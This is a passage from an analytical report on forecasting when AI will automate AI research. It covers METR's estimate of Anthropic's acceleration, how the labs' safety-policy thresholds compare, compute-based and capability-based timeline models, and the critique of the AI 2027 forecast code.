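A faster pace satisfies Anthropic's threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR's guess for AI's share, about 80%, applies to October 2026. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, so the pace with AI's contribution alone would be:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old pace

The result is sensitive to both numbers:

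| Total pace | If AI accounts for 80% of the increase | If AI accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, METR's low figure | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 times, Ord's estimate | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 times, the index | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 times, METR's high figure | 2.60 | 2.00 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it. The 1.72 figure is rough, because the index covers a whole year while the 80% applies to the end of it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

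The policy requires only a plausible case that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, and an 80% share would easily satisfy that. A stricter reader might want automation by itself to double the pace, in which case 1.72 would not be enough.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation, that the faster progress comes from more spending and other inputs. Spending has grown. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He points out that more revenue gives these companies more money for compute.

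METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its old rate, which can't explain why progress sped up. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

But a company can also spend money on compute for experiments, and running more experiments may improve its algorithms faster even if its researchers are no more productive. METR examined experiment compute and found no sign that it would hold back progress over the next year. This finding doesn't show how much experiment compute had already contributed, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have less reason to accept Imas and Garicano's explanation than they did before METR's study, but they can't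 rule it out.

The two explanations also overlap. If better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy more chips for building even better models, then AI has sped up AI progress without automating any research. Anthropic's policy lists compute as one of the other factors, so this loop wouldn't count towards the threshold, but it might be hard to separate from automation in the company's data.

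### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

After reading the study and the policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic agreed on 10 November, five days after METR published, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Rodriguez reports that the company was still evaluating the implications.

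The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. The verdict had changed since August, although METR calculated almost the same figures, 1.97 from the company's private numbers and 1.9 in the study. Someone who insists on an observed doubling could still argue that Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2.

Including expectations makes sense in a safety policy because the threshold calls for protections that take time to build, such as stronger security and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. But it complicates dating a milestone. The date becomes the day the company's forecast changed, and a more pessimistic company with identical models could have announced the milestone months earlier or later.

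Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final determination on each risk report. The policy requires an outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold, so mistakenly concluding that a model hasn't reached the threshold wouldn't trigger that requirement. Anthropic invited METR to do a review anyway, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers at the company, can also request one.

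OpenAI fulfilled a public promise by announcing the intern, whereas Anthropic took on extra obligations by announcing that it had crossed the threshold. These different incentives make Anthropic's "yes" somewhat more credible than OpenAI's, and its earlier "no" somewhat less credible. But the incentives partly overlap, because a company about to sell shares may also want investors to know that its progress is accelerating.

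Whether a company meets a threshold based on pace can also depend on how fast it chooses to go. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. If Anthropic did so, its measured pace could fall below double even though its AI was better at research than before.

### The same pace under three companies' thresholds

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Imas and Garicano gave a similar explanation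 for a different company.

On 29 November The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements can be reconciled if improvements become harder to find every year, since AI could then account for much of the progress while the overall pace stays the same. The situation may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more loosely in an interview than he would in a technical assessment. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless DeepMind publishes its index and an estimate of AI's contribution.

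The companies' safety documents also set different standards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the lower level, "High", when it helps each researcher, compared with 2024, as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. In the OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to such an engineer, which suggests that OpenAI's staff think the model has passed that level. The upper level, "Critical", includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to AI that has sped up progress substantially compared with historical rates, but gives no number.

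METR's 1.9 applies only to Anthropic, but applying the same pace to all three thresholds shows how much the wording matters:

| Company | Required pace | Baseline | Would 1.9 times be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times, observed or expected | Fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI | Not if observed, but yes if the company expects 2 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | 5 times, for several months | 2024 | No |
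| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Depends on "substantially" |

If a new generation of model used to take ten months, progress 1.9 times as fast would cut that to a little over five months. OpenAI's "Critical" level would require cutting it to two.

Each company also has a standard based on what AI can do, regardless of the pace of progress. OpenAI's is a superhuman research scientist. DeepMind's is AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's is AI that could replace all its researchers, at up to five times the cost. An AI that could do all this work at three times the cost of people would meet Anthropic's standard but probably not DeepMind's.

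## Extrapolating computing power to a date

METR's figure for Anthropic is a speed. To get a date, a forecaster also needs a distance, and one well-established method measures the distance in compute. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that reaches the milestone.
2. Estimate the effective compute behind today's best model.
3. Project how fast effective compute will grow.
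4. Find the year in which the projection meets the requirement.

If growth is steady, the last step is a division:

years to go = log<sub>10</sub>(requirement ÷ today's level) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

If a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone is six years away. The hard part is estimating how much compute the milestone needs, because nobody has yet trained such an AI.

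### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. She had no such AI to measure, so she used biology to estimate how much computation it would require, and called these estimates anchors. The central anchors started from the amount of computation a human brain does. They differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years, and learning from longer attempts takes far more computation. The highest anchor was the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, which she estimated from nematode worms alone because they are so numerous.

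Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and, as Epoch AI explains, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Her median date was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the late date mainly to step three. Cotra projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but it actually grew 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). Covering the roughly 12 orders of magnitude the model required would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one.

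About three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve 1.3-fold a year but which improved about threefold. Her main evidence was a single study of image recognition, which found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a program from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She set her estimate below that rate because she thought researchers would improve fastest on narrow, well-defined problems. Later work suggested that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

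The strange anchors distorted the forecast less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the human-brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the result. More seriously, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out, the model used single values for quantities such as efficiency growth when it should have used ranges. It therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

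### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought the method was unsound. He didn't trust the brain as a guide to what an AI would need, and he expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. People became able to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, but it would be odd to describe that change as a gain in efficiency. He also wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a forecaster laughs at the AI methods of 13 years earlier but feels sure that the current ones will lead to AGI.

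Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report didn't depend on deep learning being the route to transformative AI. Cotra had written that her median could be useful even if transformative AI came about very differently. In another essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set limits on the date.

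Cotra's picture of how AI would improve has held up better than her date. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and larger training runs have kept producing better models. Reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer, arrived in 2024 and sped up progress without changing the basic approach. But Yudkowsky had also argued that the 2050s were too late either way, because if deep learning didn't succeed sooner, people would be looking hard for something that did. Astral Codex Ten gives him credit for that argument, and the credit seems deserved.

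His doubts about the anchors themselves are still unresolved. A forecaster can compare predicted growth with actual growth every year, but can check a requirement only when some AI meets it.

### Davidson's model of rising automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model replaced the single requirement with a curve, in which AI can do a growing share of the tasks in the economy as effective compute rises. Davidson put full automation at about 10<sup>36</sup> effective operations, 20% automation four orders of magnitude lower, and 1% automation two orders below that. He based these gaps on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

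In the model, AI that does useful work also attracts investment and helps with research, so the later orders of magnitude take less time. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The model's main run reached full automation around 2040.

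*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post, reran the model with two changes. It raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, which by itself moved full automation to late 2034. It also based the compute requirement on what existing AI could do. The post guessed that the models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks and put their effective compute at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. On Davidson's curve, full automation then required 5.3 orders of magnitude more, or 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations. Both changes together moved the date to late 2028. After allowing for limits on spending, the post gave an average date of 2030, with an aggressive scenario in 2026 and a conservative one in 2035.

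The result doesn't depend very much on the 2.5% figure. If the true share was 1%, the same curve puts the requirement at 10<sup>33</sup>, and if it was 10%, at about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>. At 12-fold annual growth, those are only 1.4 years apart. The length of the curve matters more. Davidson's estimate of six orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% is based on analogies, and the aggressive scenario shortens it to 4.5. The post also places a share of AI research tasks on a curve for the whole economy, although AI may well automate AI research much earlier than other work.

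The main scenario has been consistent with the evidence so far. In it, AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, and Kwa's guess for January was already between 25% and 50%. The aggressive scenario, in which the economy is fully automated by December 2026, did not happen.

### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the method in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He set the compute requirement by comparing models instead of using brains or curves. He estimated that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years and between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and compared it to the step from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a range of three to six, and thought a second step of that size could plausibly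 produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

He treated "unhobbling" separately. This was his term for changes that let a model use the ability it already has, such as giving it tools and time to work through a problem.

Five orders of magnitude in four years is 1.25 a year. Fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute would give 1.18 a year, or 4.7 in total, so his growth estimate has held up well. His predicted date is still a year away. But equal increases in orders of magnitude don't guarantee equal gains in ability, and the count doesn't show that the ability to do AI research is one step beyond GPT-4 rather than half a step or two steps.

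### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and Epoch AI's work on the length of training runs give these growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |

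Growth in cost and chip performance accounts for the growth in training compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. If training runs grow fivefold (first row) while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold (last row), the leading companies must be running their chips for longer or taking a larger share of them. They can't keep doing either indefinitely.

Training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in computing power would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

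The leading AI developers have more room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after about five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's supply.

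The industry would then have to speed up, and money would become the obstacle. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that to keep compute growing fourfold a year, this spending would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Just doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032, more than a quarter of current world output. That could happen only if AI had made the economy grow much faster.

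Electricity also limits growth, mainly because large sites take a long time to build. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started most of the large sites they will use in 2028. This makes compute growth over the next two years easier to predict than growth in the 2030s.

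Spending hasn't slowed yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Even if spending stopped growing, progress would continue, because companies would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep getting better.

### Why nobody knows how fast efficiency improves

Efficiency is much harder to measure than compute. Researchers infer it from whatever improvement in the models compute doesn't explain.

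Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training method but use different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. Among the best models of each period, capability rose by a further 0.297 units a year that extra compute couldn't account for. Converting this into the compute it would have saved gives:

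efficiency gain = e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6 times a year

Small errors have large effects because the division is in the exponent. The estimated gain is fourfold a year from one Llama family alone and twentyfold from another. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

Other methods don't narrow the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, found published estimates with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Many rest on the false assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower one well-known estimate by as much as a factor of nine. The review's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

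Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach holds training data and model size fixed and finds an improvement of only 1.6-fold a year. The post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing AI capability falls. A company that is catching up can learn from the leader's models, so the computing power it needs may fall much faster than the amount needed to reach a new level for the first time. The amount needed to reach a new level matters more for dating a milestone that no AI has reached.

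### Gains that depend on scale

The usual calculation treats compute and efficiency as separate factors, each with its own growth rate. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on this. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, they trained small language models with and without the main inventions of that period.

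The experiments could not account for most of the efficiency gain. Together, all the changes tested made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the standard type of network before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the effects of the changes partly overlapped.

The team found the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. The transformer, invented in 2017, was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. In total, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which matter more in large runs.

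On this account, much of the yearly "progress in algorithms" came from companies using one old invention on a larger scale. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger models of one modern type becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

Slower compute growth could affect a forecast twice, once directly and again by slowing efficiency gains. But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments used no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the conclusions about 2023 extrapolate from them by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks much of the recent gain came from better training data, which the experiments didn't test. It points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training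 compute, so scale can't explain that improvement.

### Time horizons if compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. If compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon soon grow half as fast too.

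Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI would succeed on half of all one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress needed to reach them would come after compute growth slows.

The model assumes that researchers' labour, human or artificial, never limits progress, which rules out an explosion in which AI researchers improve the software without more chips. Including human researchers' labour in the model changes the results little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. The results could change a lot if the model also included AI researchers who multiply as they improve, and models in which automation feeds back into progress are designed to capture that possibility.

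Progress has already outpaced the projected dates. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, and reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 2.6 more doublings, or less than ten months at the current rate. METR also found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against a strict link between the two growth rates. The finding doesn't show that AI could keep up its present pace through a long chip shortage, because no such shortage has happened.

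### From lower loss to useful work

People trust compute trends largely because of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's training loss from the compute used to train it. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, using ten times as much compute cut the loss that better training could still remove by about 19%. Companies can predict such reductions before they start a training run, but no formula predicts how much a reduction of that size would improve a model's ability to choose a good experiment.

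Defenders of the method can reply that compute predicts other measures besides loss. Whitfill and colleagues compared smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single straight line relating time horizon to compute on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score, in turn, predicts time horizons well.

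This reply links compute to benchmark results, which is more than the critics allow, but it doesn't link benchmark results to the milestone. Forecasters still have to decide what benchmark result corresponds to AI doing 99% of AI research. Kwa's note for METR lists the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties about timelines, along with how to measure efficiency.

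### What six orders of doubt do to a date

Kwa's model shows roughly how uncertain the compute requirement is. The automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa guessed that going from 50% to 73% automation would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes 3.0 orders of magnitude with the low figure and 8.4 with the high one, a difference of 5.4. Uncertainty about how much AI can automate today adds to this, so six orders of magnitude is a reasonable round figure for the total uncertainty.

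How many years this amounts to depends on growth. Kwa has compute growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency, at the start of 2026, fivefold:

2.6 × 5 = 13 times a year, or log<sub>10</sub>(13) = 1.11 orders of magnitude

6 ÷ 1.11 = 5.4 years

Now suppose that growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, for example because compute grows by a quarter and efficiency doubles:

log<sub>10</sub>(2.5) = 0.40 orders of magnitude a year

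6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 years

To turn these into dates, take the estimate of 10<sup>27</sup> effective operations for late 2024 from *Takeoff speeds update*. Two years of 13-fold growth bring it to 1.7 × 10<sup>29</sup> at the end of 2026. Two forecasters who disagree by six orders would then expect the milestone at these times:

| Requirement | Growth of 13 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
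| 10<sup>30</sup> operations | Autumn 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 10<sup>36</sup> operations | Early 2033 | Start of 2044 |

Because computing power is growing fast, both forecasters can predict the milestone "within about six years" even though their estimates of the computing power it needs differ by a factor of a million. This may partly explain why the dates from compute-based models now cluster in the 2030s, as Sarma and colleagues report. Agreement on the decade is therefore weak evidence that forecasters understand the requirement, and their dates would diverge again if growth slowed. Sarma and colleagues want independent experts to test these models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

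The growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI's review gives an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold a year for efficiency gains. With compute growing fivefold a year, the combined growth is between 1.0 and 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, so six orders would take between 2.5 and 6 years. But forecasters can measure growth better every year, and they can learn a good deal about the next two years from the data centres now under construction.

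More data on compute won't reveal how much of it automated AI research requires. A forecaster can only rule out the amounts that AI passes without reaching the milestone, as current models have already ruled out Cotra's anchor for an AI that plans only seconds ahead. If she spreads her probability evenly over the six orders of magnitude above today's level, 13-fold annual growth covers 19% of it each year, and 2.5-fold growth covers less than 7%.

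## Extrapolating AI capability to a date

Because the compute requirement is so uncertain, many forecasters extrapolate AI capabilities instead of inputs such as compute. They still need a present level, a growth rate and a threshold for the milestone, but they can measure the present level in the same units as the threshold.

### From 27 hours to ten years

The best public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues:

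months to go = 3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(target length ÷ 27 hours)

METR's older trend, with a doubling every seven months, gives dates almost twice as far away.

| Target length | Working hours | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten years | 20,000 | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |
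| 125 years | 250,000 | 13.2 | 47 months | 92 months |

Extrapolated from December 2026, the faster trend reaches a one-month horizon in autumn 2027 and a ten-year horizon in autumn 2029. The slower trend reaches a ten-year horizon in mid-2032. Requiring 80% success delays each date by about two doublings, since recent 80% horizons are roughly a quarter as long.

The trend line passes through every task length in the table, so someone has to decide which length corresponds to the AC. In a discussion under a post by the AI Futures Project, a physicist argued that one month at 80% reliability might be enough, because an AI that does a month's work in 20 minutes is already superhuman. He put the upper limit at ten years, about as much programming as one engineer does in a career. Eli Lifland estimates that the AC requires a task length of 125 years.

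These long requirements allow for differences between METR's tests and real work. In 2025 Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, timed against the best engineers. He converted this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are less expert. This 20-fold increase is a guess. One reader pointed out that METR runs models with fairly basic software around them, and that better software could lower the requirement by breaking a long project into short pieces. The group's reply accepted that a somewhat lower requirement would be reasonable.

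The growth rate is also disputed. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute and companies can no longer increase it as fast. Tenfold a year corresponds to METR's current doubling time, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

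The AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, the long-run trend, which began in 2019, would last until about 2033. The faster trend since 2024 would last until about 2029, barely long enough to reach a time horizon of ten years.

### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method extrapolates in this way. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need one of ten years. They then added about four months to the date for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public does, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

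They also allowed the trend to bend. Each gave a 10% chance that doublings would get slower. Jurkovic gave 40%, and Lifland 45%, to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case the time needed for *n* doublings is:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) ÷ 0.1

Before the other adjustments, the middle values give these dates:

| | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's ten years |
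|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | End of 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | Summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Lifland requires a task length 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference delays the forecast date by 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months on the curve where doublings speed up. The choice of task length therefore matters much less to a forecaster who is confident that doublings will speed up.

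The argument for a bend is that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. The AI Futures Project adds a toy model. Suppose an AI starts any task with the equivalent of eight hours of human work already done, because it knows so much, but then works more slowly than a person. The person catches up after:

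horizon = 8 hours ÷ (1 − AI's pace as a share of the person's)

If the AI works at half the person's pace, its horizon is 16 hours. Raising its pace to three-quarters of the person's doubles the horizon to 32 hours. An equal increase, to the person's full pace, makes the horizon infinite because the person never catches up.

The physicist objected that neither people nor AI produce results at a constant rate, and that extra computing time brings smaller and smaller gains. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago and have kept improving at a steady rate, with no leap to infinity. The group replied that the toy model gives similar results when the lines curve, but conceded that a steady exponential with a lower requirement was also reasonable.

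Part of this disagreement is about what a horizon means. In the toy model, it is the task length beyond which a person would do better than the AI. METR instead measures how often the AI succeeds, regardless of how a person would have done. An AI could therefore beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon by METR's definition, if it failed half of all hundred-year tasks.

### A benchmark and seven gaps

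Lifland preferred the second method, which begins with RE-Bench, METR's small set of AI research problems. The method estimates when AI will score 1.5, about what he and Jurkovic thought the best human could reach in eight hours. It then adds up the gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and doing all the coding at a leading company, measuring each in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives each forecaster's median.

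| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

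The sums are only a guide. They understate the model's median total, because the model draws each gap at random from a wide, skewed distribution. But they show where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch expected the shortest wait for longer tasks and much longer waits for nearly everything else.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch says the biggest disagreement is about feedback. Developers train models with ratings or automatic tests, and a vague six-month project offers neither. If people need six months to produce an example or check a result, he finds it hard to see how a company could train an AI for such work much faster. He also doubts that skill with small programs carries over to changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000. He expects the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. He thinks the most likely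 unforeseen obstacle is teamwork among agents, which have to divide up a job and combine the results.

FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. The evidence so far fits its worry about feedback fairly well. On tasks that a program can check, horizons have grown at least as fast as the others expected, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The gaps, though, are estimates of how hard it will be to improve a technology that doesn't exist yet, so past data can't show whether they are right.

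### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after reading the forecast's code as well as its text. The most serious objection is that the bending curve makes the horizon infinite by a fixed date, whatever its starting length. In the formula above, 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Starting from March 2025, they end in December 2028. When someone replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still 2026 and its median was 2035.

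Late in the curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asks what could cause that, since chips, data and staff barely change in five weeks and the model counts AI's help with research separately. Lifland answers that the step from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than the step from one day to ten. Nobody has data on tasks that long, so both are arguing from intuition.

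For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic describe fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never uses the result. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the 80% interval of the fitted curve. The fit also depended on a guess about the highest possible score. When titotal estimated that maximum from the data, the curve implied that AI had almost stopped improving on RE-Bench. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably replied that this couldn't be right, because known solutions already scored twice as high as the estimated maximum.

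titotal also ran the model's formula for AI's own contribution backwards. It implied that progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, when Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was between 3% and 30%. The authors later found a bug in the same formula. They had meant to apply growth to the gain from AI, so that a 1.1-fold speed-up counts as 0.1, but the code applied it to the whole 1.1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research was supposed to go 1.87 times as fast as without AI, and the code made it 3.06 times. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, this brought the median forward by about nine months.

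Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent their model, dropped one of their arguments for the bend, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. But they disagreed that forecasters should leave out whatever they can't measure. They argued that AI's help with research obviously matters, so a rough guess about it is better than implicitly assuming zero. They called their model the "least bad" available and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

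Other responses fall in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* complains that titotal demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the faults but argues that people can still use such a model to make decisions. Both points are fair about forecasting in general, but they don't justify the bending curve, which was given 40% or 45% of the probability and could produce an early date from almost any input.

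### Six curves, 18 months later

To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the METR results of early 2025. These are the dates on which each reaches the two required lengths, at 80% success:

| Curve | 1.5 months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s bending curve, with Jurkovic's values and AI's help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
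| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The top two have failed. If 80% horizons are a quarter of 50% horizons, the best public models now have 80% horizons of about seven hours, far short of 1.5 months. Growth from 15 minutes to seven hours in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months. That is between METR's long-run trend and the 2024–2025 rate, much closer to the latter, and very near the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic guessed. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough.

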